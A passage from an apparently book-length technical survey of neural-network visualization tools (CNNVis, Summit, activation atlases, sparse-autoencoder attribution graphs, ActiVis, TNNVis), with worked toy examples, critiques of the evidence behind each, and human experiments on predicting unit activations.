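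Here the display led to a specific diagnosis, and a change to the model based on it worked. This doesn't prove the diagnosis, because batch normalization makes many networks easier to train and might have fixed a different fault too. Still, CNNVis saved the expert work, since he had spent a long time printing debugging information and had given up. He could have counted the inactive units with a few lines of code, but only if he had known to look for them.

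### Summit: counting active units and strong influences

CNNVis gives every class its own column, which becomes unwieldy with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Summit, a program by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), instead draws a separate graph for each class, using two counts to build it. It works on Inception-V1, whose nine main blocks of layers run from "mixed3a" near the input to "mixed5b" just before the class scores.

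The first is activation aggregation, which finds the units that are most active on images of a class. For each layer, it has four steps:

1. For every image i and unit j, take the largest value in the unit's feature map, Z_ij.
2. Divide by the total for the image, so that the units' shares add up to 1: Z′_ij = Z_ij / Σ_k Z_ik.
3. Starting with the largest share, mark units until their shares add up to about 3%.
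4. Let A_cj be the number of images in class c on which unit j was marked.

The 3% limit is less strict than it sounds, because the average share in a layer of 500 units is only 0.2%. Hohman and colleagues use a feature map's largest value because an average would make a strong response to a small object look weak.

The second count, neuron-influence aggregation, looks for links. A convolutional unit adds up one partial map for each unit in the layer below:

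Y_j = Σ_i X_i ∗ K_i^(j),

where X_i is the feature map of lower unit i, K_i^(j) is the part of filter j that applies to it, and ∗ stands for convolution. Summit measures the influence of i on j by the largest value in their partial map:

L_ij = max(X_i ∗ K_i^(j)).

For each image, Summit finds the five units in the lower layer that most influence each unit in the upper layer. I_cij is the number of images in class c for which lower unit i is among the top five for upper unit j.

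Summit combines the two counts into one large graph for the class, with units as nodes and the influence counts as the strengths of the links. To choose which nodes to keep, it runs Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking web pages. An imaginary walker starts at a unit chosen in proportion to its activation count, follows links in proportion to their strength, and sometimes jumps to a new starting unit. Units that the walker visits often get high scores. To form the class's attribution graph, Summit keeps the highest-scoring units in each layer until they make up 7.5% of the layer's total score.

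Each node is a synthetic image of a unit, and its size depends on the unit's activation count. Hovering over a node shows ten example images. Each graph summarizes one class, about 1,200 of ImageNet's 1.2 million images. A machine with eight graphics processors produced all 1,000 graphs in under 24 hours.

### A toy attribution graph

Take a lower layer with units L1, L2 and L3 and an upper layer with units H1, H2 and H3. To keep the arithmetic short, each feature map has a single position, the biases are zero, and Summit marks only the top unit at every step. The weights are:

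| | Into H1 | Into H2 | Into H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From L1 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| From L2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| From L3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The class has three photographs, which produce these activations:

| Photograph | L1 | L2 | L3 | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3 |

In the lower layer, L1 is the most active unit on two photographs and L2 on one, so their activation counts are 2 and 1. In the upper layer, H1 and H2 also have counts of 2 and 1. L3 and H3 have counts of zero.

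In the first photograph, L1's influence on H1 is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, L2's is 3 and L3's is 1, so Summit marks L2. It also marks L2 for the other two photographs, so the link from L2 to H1 gets a count of 3. The links from L1 to H2 and from L2 to H3 also get counts of 3, and all the others get zero.

For the PageRank step, Summit divides each activation count by the largest count in its layer, which gives starting weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 in both layers. Suppose the links only lead upwards, and the walker follows one from a lower unit half the time and otherwise jumps. H1 scores 1 from jumps plus 0.125 from L2, or 1.125. H2 scores 0.5 from jumps plus 0.5 from L1, or 1. H3 scores 0.125, all from L2. Keeping the top two units in each layer leaves two links, L1 to H2 and L2 to H1.

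Linking the most active unit in each layer would have joined L1 to H1 instead, because both are highly active on this class. That link would have been misleading, since L1 provides only 1.2 of H1's 5.2 on the first photograph and 0.4 of its 8.4 on the third. Summit avoids this problem by using influence counts rather than co-activation.

### Weight, influence and the effect of removing a unit

Ablation can test what a link means in the toy network. This table shows what happens to an upper unit on the first photograph if one of the lower units is set to zero:

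| Link | Weight | Activation × weight | Upper unit after the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 to H1 | 1 | 3 | Falls from 5.2 to 2.2 |
| L3 to H1 | 1 | 1 | Falls from 5.2 to 4.2 |
| L2 to H3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Stays at 0 |
| L1 to H3 | −1 | −6 | Rises from 0 to 2.5 |

A display of weights, like the one in CNNVis, would draw the first two links equally strong, although removing L2 has three times the effect of removing L3. Summit's influence measure gets these two right because it includes the activations. For H3, however, it marks L2 as the main influence, even though removing L2 changes nothing on this photograph, and misses L1, which keeps H3 switched off. Summit uses the largest value in the partial map, so it ignores strong inhibition. The PageRank step happens to remove H3 from the toy network's graph, but in a real network, the graph can include a suppressed unit and omit the unit that suppresses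 it.

A bigger problem is that an attribution graph doesn't necessarily explain the network's answer. The graph stops at mixed5b, and neither count uses the class scores. Summit also selects images by their label, so the graph for "tench", a kind of fish, describes how Inception-V1 processes photographs of tenches, including those it gets wrong. A very active unit with no effect on the score, like unit C in the first section, could still appear in the graph.

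### Hands, quills and picture frames

The tench graph is Hohman and colleagues' best-known example. They expected units for fish and water, but the early layers of the graph contained many units for fingers, hands and people. The first units for fish and scales appeared in the middle of the network, and these responded to the body, not to eyes, faces or fins. They then found that most of the training photographs of tench show a person holding up the fish, and concluded that the network uses its people detectors to recognize a tench.

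Hands and tenches occur together in the training photographs, so the network could well have learned to use the hands to recognize the fish. But these photographs would activate hand detectors in any network that has them, whether or not the detectors help it recognize tenches. Measuring the "tench" score after covering the hands or ablating the hand units would have shown whether the network relied on them.

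For comparison, Hohman and colleagues chose the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from holding it. Its graph had no people detectors and few units for parts of fish, but many for textures such as stripes and quills. The lack of people detectors suggests that the tench result isn't an artefact that Summit produces for every fish, but one would also expect no people detectors if the graph simply reflected the contents of the photographs.

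Two other examples compare classes. Hohman and colleagues used the activation counts to find the classes most similar to "horsecart" at each depth. These were machines in the early layers, such as harvesters and snowplows, then animals in the middle layers, such as bison and oxen, and machines again at the end. The graphs for black bears and brown bears shared many units in the middle of the network and diverged later into units for fur and faces of different colours. Hohman and colleagues suggest that the network tells the bears apart by colour, which they could have tested easily by recolouring the fur in a few photographs.

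Hohman and colleagues did not confirm any of these findings by changing the model or the input. The closest they came was removing five units from the counts and generating all the graphs again. These units, including one that responded to the edge of the picture, were highly active whatever the photograph showed and had appeared as important features of many classes. Removing them from the counts cleaned up the display but did not test what they do in the network.

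### The activation atlas: a map of combinations

Both programs treat single units as the building blocks, even if CNNVis draws them in groups. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, instead display the combinations of activations that occur in practice. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and picked one random position in each. At that position, they recorded the activations of all the units in a layer, which may be a list of 512 numbers. They then made the atlas as follows:

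1. Use UMAP, a method that places similar lists of numbers close together, to arrange the million lists on a flat map.
2. Divide the map into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
3. Make a synthetic image for each average.
4. Label the cell with the class whose score the average most supports, estimated from activations and gradients.

The third step needs an image that activates the units in the right proportions. If v is the average list and h is the list that the synthetic image produces, maximizing h·v alone can favour an image that strongly activates just one unit. With v = (3, 4), the list (10, 0) scores 30, while the perfect match (3, 4) scores 25. Carter and colleagues multiply the score by a power of the cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction. Multiplying once lowers the first score to 18 and leaves the second at 25.

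In an atlas of a middle layer, sand and water occupy separate areas that both support "sandbar", while in the last layer one area combines them. For "fireboat", the middle layer has areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network must also use other features, such as water, to tell the two classes apart. How these features combine would be hard to see in a display of one unit at a time.

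Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to make predictions, which they tested by changing photographs. When they compared the areas that support "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark areas looked like a baseball. A baseball's red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and the pink inside of its mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

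Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, or about half when they also chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up the original object. This is much better evidence than any of the examples from Summit, since the display suggested a change to the input and the change often had the predicted effect. The success rate doesn't apply to the whole atlas, because Carter and colleagues selected the patches and note that many comparisons suggest none that work.

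Unlike the graphs in CNNVis and Summit, an activation atlas doesn't show the links between neurons. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017) notes that displays that draw a network's components as points can show relationships among many components, but not how the network connects them. Similar features also land in different places in different layers of an atlas, so a user can't follow a feature such as sand from one layer to the next. The layout depends on the UMAP settings and the grid size, and averaging within a cell can hide a rare combination of activations.

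### Sparse autoencoder features as nodes

A polysemantic unit makes a poor node in a graph. If it responds to both cat faces and car fronts, it may have links from whiskers and from headlights, and a path through it can connect an input related to one meaning with an output related to the other. Researchers who study language models have therefore built graphs whose nodes are features from sparse autoencoders, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the idea to images.

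The autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list z and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training sets the two weight matrices and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features easier to interpret than single neurons in every layer.

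For each image patch, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. The 2025 paper trains an autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and uses its features, averaged over the patches, as nodes. An extra node in each layer holds what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

To decide which links to draw, the method estimates how much an earlier feature u affects the class score through a later feature d:

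importance(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the score for the class relative to the average score of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation in the dataset. Suppose u is 4 on this image and its median is 1. If raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and raising d by 1 raises the score by 2, the importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. This estimates how far the score would fall if u returned to its usual value and only d passed on the change. A link in Summit has no such connection to the class score.

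The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that matter most to those, and so on back to the first layer. In the graph for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early features respond to green, the middle ones respond to round shapes and then round fruit, and a feature for the apple itself appears in layer 9. The researchers also traced a curve detector this way and found that the network builds it from line detectors, much as others had found in Inception-V1.

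Gradients only estimate the effect of a change, so the researchers also tested the graphs by ablation on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score remains when only the features in the graph keep their activations, on a scale where the full network scores 100% and an empty graph scores 0%. Causality measures how much the later features in the graph weaken when earlier ones are ablated. Both are averages over graphs of different sizes. For a standard vision transformer, the results were:

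| Nodes in the graph | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Features selected by the method | 94.1% | 54.5% |
| Features selected at random | 30.2% | 35.6% |
| Neurons selected by the same method | 61.4% | not measured |

The selected features clearly account for most of the score. The evidence for the links between them is weaker, because ablating random features in a random graph already reduces the later ones by about a third. The causality test also removes all the selected features in a layer at once, so it doesn't show whether each link is right. Without a correction to the gradients, faithfulness was only 74.2%.

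A further experiment ran the kind of test that the tench graph lacked. Many of ImageNet's photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and earlier research had found that networks rely on it. In the graph for one such photograph, features for graffiti, containers and wheels linked to the final "freight car" feature. The researchers ablated the graffiti feature and similarly misleading features in six other classes. They measured how well the network could tell photographs that contain only the misleading feature from photographs of the real class, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses every training image of a class reached 0.917.

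The ablation shows that the network was using the graffiti. But the researchers chose seven classes in which others had already reported misleading features, so the result doesn't show how often a person could discover an unknown problem from such a graph.

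## ActiVis: comparing instances and subsets at Facebook

CNNVis and Summit summarize many images at once, while Harley's diagram shows the response to a single drawing. To understand why a model fails on certain inputs, an engineer needs to see those inputs next to a larger group. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool built for this comparison on Facebook's internal machine learning platform. The tool shows single inputs (instances) and averages over groups of inputs (subsets) as rows of the same table.

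The networks in this section classify text, not images. The paper's main example is a CNN that sorts questions by what they ask for, and the three people who tried ActiVis in its case studies also worked with text classifiers. ActiVis can handle images too, but the paper doesn't include an example with images.

### What the engineers asked for

The project began in April 2016 and went through twelve months of redesign. Kahng and colleagues worked with over 15 Facebook engineers, researchers and data scientists, who described two ways of examining a model. Many kept a collection of test cases, which were inputs with known right answers. For instance, a model that detects when someone needs transport should react to "Let's take a cab". Others preferred to compare groups of inputs, such as articles on different topics, because each input consisted of thousands of numbers and was hard to interpret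 on its own.

The discussions produced six needs, which shaped the design:

| Need | What ActiVis offers |
|---|---|
| Models that take text, images, numbers or a mixture | Developers can write their own functions to define subsets |
| Training data with billions of rows | Averages over subsets, and a sample of the instances |
| Networks with many layers and branches | A diagram of the structure, separate from the activations |
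| New models every day | A connection that takes three function calls |
| Many ways to group instances | Subsets defined by label, wording, features or model output |
| Instances and groups together | One table for both |

### Three linked views

The first view is the computation graph, a diagram of the network's operations with the input on the left and the output on the right. ActiVis draws the arrays of numbers that pass between operations as nodes, so that the user can click on them to see activations. The TensorFlow diagram shows these arrays as lines.

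Clicking one opens the second view, the neuron activation panel, which mainly consists of a matrix with a column for each neuron and a row for each instance or subset. A darker circle means a stronger activation. ActiVis starts with one subset per class, and the user can add others, such as all questions that contain "where". The user can sort the columns by their average activation for one class. If the columns are sorted from dark to light for "location", an instance whose row also fades from left to right has a similar activation pattern to that class.

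A t-SNE projection next to the matrix shows each instance as a dot on a two-dimensional map. t-SNE, which is unrelated to the deconvnet's projection, is designed to place instances with similar activations near each other. Pointing at a subset's row highlights its dots on the map, and clicking a dot adds that instance to the matrix.

The third view, the instance selection panel, shows each instance as a small square. It groups the squares by their correct label, with correctly classified instances on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The fill colour shows the correct label and the border colour the label the network predicted, so errors of the same kind are easy to spot. Pointing at a square shows the instance's text.

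### Questions that begin "What is"

A text CNN first replaces each word with a list of numbers. A filter then covers a few neighbouring words at a time, as an image filter covers a patch of pixels. "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" has eight words, so a two-word filter fits in seven positions. Max pooling keeps only the largest of the seven outputs, so later layers receive the strength of the best match but not its position.

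Kahng and colleagues explain ActiVis through a fictional user, Susan, who has trained such a network on a public dataset of 5,500 questions. Each question has one of six labels, including "number", "location" and "description". The network and the data are real, but Susan's use of the tool is hypothetical.

Susan opens the last hidden layer. The rows for the six classes look clearly different, which seems a good sign, but on the t-SNE map the dots of different classes mix. In the instance panel, she sees that the network has misclassified many of the numeric questions, often as requests for descriptions. These questions often begin with "What is", as requests for descriptions typically do, but "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" asks for a number.

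She adds two correctly classified and two misclassified instances to the matrix, and their patterns are very different. She then creates a subset of all questions beginning with "What is". Its row has no visible pattern, which she takes as a sign that the network hasn't learned to tell the different kinds of "What is" question apart. She decides to train new models with other settings, such as filters that cover more words. This is sensible because a filter needs four words to cover "What is the diameter" at once. The example ends before she has any results from the new models.

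The instance panel is the most useful part of this example. It led Susan to a specific pattern in the errors, though she found it by reading the questions rather than looking at activations. The comparison of four instances is less informative than it seems. The output layer computes its answer only from the last hidden layer, so questions that receive different answers must have different activations there.

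The patternless row is also weak evidence. Questions that begin with "What is" belong to several classes, so their average would look mixed even if the network classified all of them correctly. A more direct test would be to reword the question as "How wide is a golf ball?" and see whether the predicted class changes to "number". Susan could also compare the error rates of numeric questions with and without the opening "What is".

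### How two subsets can have the same average

ActiVis computes all the subset rows with one matrix multiplication. The matrix S has a row for each instance and a column for each subset, with a 1 wherever the instance belongs to the subset. The matrix A holds the activations, with a row for each instance and a column for each neuron. The product SᵀA, where Sᵀ is the transpose of S, contains the sum of each neuron's activations over each subset. Dividing each row by the size of its subset gives the averages.

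Suppose a layer has two neurons, D and N, where D supports the answer "description" and N supports "number". Here are the activations for four questions:

| Question | D | N |
|---|---|---|
| What is an atom? | 1 | 0 |
| What is the diameter of a golf ball? | 0 | 1 |
| Tell me about atoms. | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tell me the diameter of a golf ball. | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With "What is" and "Tell me" as the two subsets, the calculation is:

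```
      S              A             SᵀA        divided by 2
   1     0       1     0
   1     0       0     1          1   1        0.5   0.5
   0     1       0.5   0.5        1   1        0.5   0.5
   0     1       0.5   0.5
```

The network separates the two "What is" questions perfectly and can't separate the "Tell me" questions at all, yet the two subsets have identical rows, so Susan's row could have come from either situation.

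Adding the four questions as separate rows shows the difference immediately, which is a good reason to show instances and subsets together. If there are hundreds of questions, the user can define narrower subsets instead. "What is" questions labeled "description" would have the row (1, 0), and those labeled "number" would have (0, 1).

The number of multiplications is the product of the numbers of instances, subsets and neurons. If the subsets and neurons stay the same, the calculation time grows linearly with the number of instances. Kahng and colleagues tested ActiVis on data that included a set of 5 million training instances. With 20 subsets and 100 neurons, such a set would require 10 billion multiplications, but the resulting matrix would have only 2,000 entries. They report that the calculation takes about as long as testing the model on the same data.

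### Why ActiVis includes t-SNE

One researcher at Facebook asked for more detail than averages provide. Kahng and colleagues first tried adding the variance and distribution of each neuron's activations. This would have worked in the example above, since D varies among the "What is" questions and is constant among the "Tell me" questions.

Other researchers warned that such summaries could miss patterns involving several neurons. If the two "Tell me" questions in the example instead had activations of (1, 1) and (0, 0), each neuron would be at 1 once and at 0 once in both subsets, so the averages and variances would match. But D and N would be active together in one subset and never together in the other. A map with a dot for each instance can show this difference, so the ActiVis team added one made with t-SNE.

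t-SNE works by turning distances into shares. If d_ij is the distance between the activations of instances i and j, the share that i assigns to j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

where the sum covers all instances other than i. The width σ_i differs between instances, because t-SNE chooses it so that each one has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The program then moves the dots around until shares computed from their positions on the map, with a slightly different formula, match these as well as possible. Anything about the data that doesn't affect the shares can't affect the map either.

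Take an instance with two others, B and C:

| Data | Distance to B | Distance to C | σ | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Ten times as spread out | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Same amount added to all squared distances | 10.05 | 10.20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The second row shows why a cluster's size on the map is a poor guide to its spread in the data. *t-viSNE* (2020), which describes a tool for checking such maps, gives an example in which t-SNE drew three clusters with different spreads at about the same size. The tool can colour the dots by their original density to show the lost differences in spread.

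The third row is more worrying. It can be produced by giving each instance its own neuron, with an activation of about 7.07 for that instance and 0 for all the others, which adds 100 to every squared distance. C was twice as far away as B and is now only 1.5% further, yet the shares haven't changed. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves more generally that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data with arbitrarily weak separation. In one of its examples, t-SNE produced two distinct clusters from data whose distances were almost all the same. Moving a single data point can also disrupt the clusters on the map.

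The gaps between clusters are unreliable too. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats the standard advice not to read them as distances in the original data, and finds that analysts commonly ignore it.

Kahng and colleagues use t-SNE maps to compare three layers of the question classifier, and observe that the clusters become clearer towards the output. This may well be true, because training pushes the classes apart. But the maps can't show how much the separation increased, since t-SNE could draw the same clusters whether a layer separates the classes weakly or strongly. Comparing the distances between classes with the distances within them, using the original activations, would measure the separation directly. Susan's mixed dots should be interpreted with some caution for the same reason, though she could use the instance panel to confirm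 that the network was making many errors.

### Two abandoned designs and the limits of scale

The first version of ActiVis displayed every layer at once, with dots for the subset averages and a green background for the activations of one instance. Since there was only one background, users couldn't compare two instances. The second version solved that problem by giving instances and subsets the same kind of row, but it drew a separate matrix for each operation, and a complex model could have close to a hundred matrices. Engineers were usually interested in only a few, and some doubted that the design would work for other models. The final version therefore shows the model's structure in a graph and draws a matrix only for the nodes the user selects.

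ActiVis similarly saves computation by storing activations only for nodes that the model's developer has listed in advance, such as the last hidden layer, though users can request others. To connect a model, the developer adds three function calls to its training code. The model's users then open ActiVis from a link on the results page without writing any code.

The instance panel shows about 1,000 instances by default, and users can add their own test cases. A sample of this size is enough to reveal common errors, but if an error affects one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including an example. The subset averages use the full dataset, but one unusual input hardly changes an average over thousands. To investigate a rare problem, users must therefore already suspect it and either add an example or define a subset for it. One engineer suggested that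 ActiVis should recommend interesting subsets, which Kahng and colleagues left for future work.

### Three one-hour sessions

Kahng and colleagues evaluated the finished tool in separate 60-minute sessions with three Facebook employees, whom they call Bob, Dave and Carol. Bob and Dave were software engineers working on models that detect what a user intends to do, and Carol was a data scientist with a doctorate in natural language processing. Each session began with 20 minutes of questions about the participant's usual work. After an introduction to ActiVis, the participants explored their own models and data while thinking aloud.

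Participants used real models from their jobs, which made the sessions more realistic than a set exercise. But the study had no comparison condition, such as a session with the platform's existing charts, and did not measure how quickly or accurately participants found problems. It is therefore unclear whether they would have noticed the same things without ActiVis.

Bob started with the computation graph and worked out where his network adds padding, the blank filler around its input. In the output of the convolutional layer, he saw that some words produced strong activations, while others he had expected to matter produced little. He thought the first group might be more useful for classification. Strong activations don't always affect the answer, so he would have had to delete a word and run the network again to check.

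Carol noticed that some instances had similar activations, although their texts seemed very different. This could be a fault or a sign that the network was working well. "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" and "How many people live in Oslo?" share few words, but a good question classifier should still produce similar activations for them in its last layers. To find out which explanation was right, she would need to check whether the similar instances belonged to the same class.

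She also found neurons that weren't active at all. If they use ReLU, their activations are never negative, so an average of zero over a subset containing the entire dataset would show that they are inactive on every instance. Removing such a neuron would make the network smaller without changing its predictions on that data, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from retraining.

Carol thought that different training settings might improve the model and decided to change them, but the paper doesn't report what happened next. No participant's observation led to a measured improvement, so the evidence for ActiVis is weaker than the evidence for CNNVis, which helped an expert repair a failed training run.

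The paper's example of ActiVis leading to better models is a usage scenario that Kahng and colleagues wrote after talking to several teams. Alice, a research scientist, works on ranking models, which choose content to recommend. She sees that many neurons have activations close to zero, so she trains models with fewer neurons, and some of them perform better. She then finds a neuron that is active mainly for one subset, which Kahng and colleagues take as a sign that it may be useful for prediction. But the ablation experiments on class selectivity showed that many selective units are unimportant. Kahng and colleagues planned a long-term study of how ActiVis affects model training at Facebook, which would have been a much better test than three single sessions.

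### TNNVis: subset averages as an animation

*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Text Analytics*, by Nie, Healey and colleagues, describes TNNVis, another tool that compares instances and subsets in text networks. (This is not the Nie who analysed the deconvnet.) TNNVis displays the whole network at once. The network in the main example predicts the part of speech of a single word of up to 27 characters. It has 75 filters, a hidden layer of 100 neurons and 27 possible answers.

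TNNVis colours each link in the fully connected layers by the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the link's weight, which is its contribution to the next neuron's sum, whereas ActiVis shows only activations. TNNVis can also subtract one saved pattern from another and colour the entire network by the difference. Nie, Healey and colleagues see this as an advantage over ActiVis, where users compare activations only at the nodes they have selected.

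To show a subset, TNNVis runs its instances one after another and displays the average so far. When the researchers ran 100 nouns through one network and 100 verbs through another, the colours fluctuated for the first 30 to 50 words and then settled. The deep learning experts who worked with them concluded that a common set of highly active neurons and links was responsible for each class.

An average settles down whether or not the network responds consistently, however. When the nth instance x arrives, the average m changes by

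(x − m) / n.

If activations lie between 0 and 1, the 50th word can't change the average by more than 0.02. A neuron that alternates between 1 and 0 ends up with a steady average of 0.5, although it never has an activation of 0.5. It would be better evidence of a pattern typical of nouns if two separate sets of nouns had similar averages, and both differed from the average of a random set of words.

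In a fully connected version of the network, the experts also found that most links into the output layer were negative for every word they tried. They suggested that the network works by elimination, collecting evidence against classes instead of for them. The signs alone don't justify this interpretation, because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same number to all the weights from a hidden neuron to the output layer shifts every class score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network with mostly positive links could therefore give identical answers.

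Nie, Healey and colleagues also examined a larger network with 1,200 filters. For each word the experts tried, most feature maps were inactive, and the experts inferred that fewer filters might be enough. As with Carol's neurons, that inference depends on whether the same filters are inactive for every word. The paper doesn't report training a smaller network to test this.

### What happened to ActiVis

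Facebook's engineers reached ActiVis through FBLearner Flow, the company's platform for training models. In May 2016, Facebook reported in *Introducing FBLearner Flow* that more than 25% of its engineering team used the platform. Chau, one of the creators of ActiVis, describes ActiVis on his website as deployed on a platform "used by 25% engineers". That figure is for the platform and dates from a month after work on ActiVis began, so it doesn't show how many people used the tool.

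Meta's *Evolution of AI Training Orchestration with Serverless Ecosystem* reports that over 1,100 teams still use the platform and explains how engineers rebuilt the system that schedules its work. The article doesn't mention ActiVis, so it doesn't show whether the tool survived the rebuilding.

Kahng has since worked mainly on tools for language models. *LLM Comparator* (2024) helps users evaluate two models side by side, and *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2026) is about expanding test sets to refine a model's behaviour. In 2016, Facebook's engineers described a similar habit of keeping their own test cases to check each new model.

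## Experiments on whether people can predict activations

A picture of what a unit responds to should help people predict the unit's activation on new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an experiment where every answer is either right or wrong. Earlier studies had asked people to predict a network's final decision. To the researchers' knowledge, theirs was the first to ask people to predict the activations of intermediate units.

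### One trial

The participant sees two sets of nine reference images for one unit. The images in one set activate the unit strongly, and those in the other activate it as weakly as possible, where activation means the average over the unit's feature map. Between the sets are two new photographs, the query images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant chooses the one they think activates it strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 below it, which also records how confident they are. Guessing would be right half the time. After the choice, a green frame marks the correct photograph.

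Some trials are harder than they sound. For one unit in the third of Inception-V1's nine main blocks, the strong synthetic images showed eyes and earthy colours, while the weak ones showed eyes and limb-like shapes. One participant's strong query image was a photograph of a frog, which has all of these features. Eight of the ten participants still answered correctly for this unit with synthetic references, and nine did with exemplars.

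### Exemplars against synthetic images

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs, and 45 units of Inception-V1. Borowski and colleagues chose 36 units at random and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Each participant completed trials with synthetic images, with exemplars and with no references. The synthetic images were generated with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, including its diversity term.

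The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and 80 units. It also varied how many reference images people saw.

| Reference images | Synthetic images | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment: nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

(The margins are two standard errors. The paper's results section gives 64% instead of 65% for the single synthetic image.)

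Synthetic images clearly helped participants, who were close to chance without reference images. Exemplars helped more, although Borowski and colleagues had included them only as a simple baseline. When participants in the first experiment answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars than with synthetic images.

The score for synthetic images changed by ten points between the two experiments, while the score for exemplars hardly changed. This may be because most of the units were different. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison online with 260 people and a subset of the units from the first experiment. Participants scored 84 ± 3% with exemplars and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images. With nine images per set, exemplars therefore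 lead by between 10 and 19 points.

Experts did not do significantly better than lay people. When Borowski and colleagues tested each kind of reference separately, the hand-picked units were not significantly easier than the random ones. When they combined the two kinds, they found a small but significant effect (p = 0.035). That the difference was so small is mildly reassuring about published feature visualizations, which are often hand-picked, although nine hand-picked units and ten participants are few.

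Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For one unit, only four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images, but nine were right with exemplars. For another, it was the other way round. In both cases, the less helpful references were very diverse, and it was hard to see what they had in common. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

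The synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the exemplars did, and this difference is hard to remove. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization early, when the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

### Why the scores are upper bounds

Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could reach, so they made the two query images as different as possible in activation. They drew the weak image from the 20 photographs with the lowest activations among 50,000, and the strong one from the 110 with the highest.

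A person's accuracy depends heavily on how far apart the two activations are. Suppose a person estimates each photograph's activation with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 4. The error in the difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2 = 5.66. If the true activations are 10 apart, the person picks the right photograph in 96% of trials. If they are 2 apart, the same person is right in only 64%, despite understanding the unit equally well. Someone who uses a visualization tool on ordinary photographs will mostly see pairs whose activations are close together.

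In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could predict less extreme activations in two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same extreme reference images but drew the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. The 99th percentile is still a strong activation, which only about 12,000 photographs in a training set of 1.2 million exceed. Even so, accuracy with exemplars dropped steeply at the 99th percentile and continued to fall at the lower two. With synthetic images, it fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers didn't test them at the lower percentiles.

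The harder queries could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to another lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the units' activations, and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly rather than separate peaks. I don't think this rules it out, since a smooth curve can still mix different kinds of photographs. But even if a unit does respond this way, the extreme images would be a poor guide to what usually activates it, as with the polysemantic unit described earlier.

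### Nine networks with similar scores

The 2023 study mainly tested whether larger and newer networks have units that are easier to interpret. One reason to expect this was that a network with more units might not need to pack several features into one unit. Another was that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine networks along four lines:

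| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From Inception-V1 (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Architecture | Inception-V1, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on 1 million images, and versions first trained on 400 million captioned images with CLIP |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50 and a version trained to resist them |

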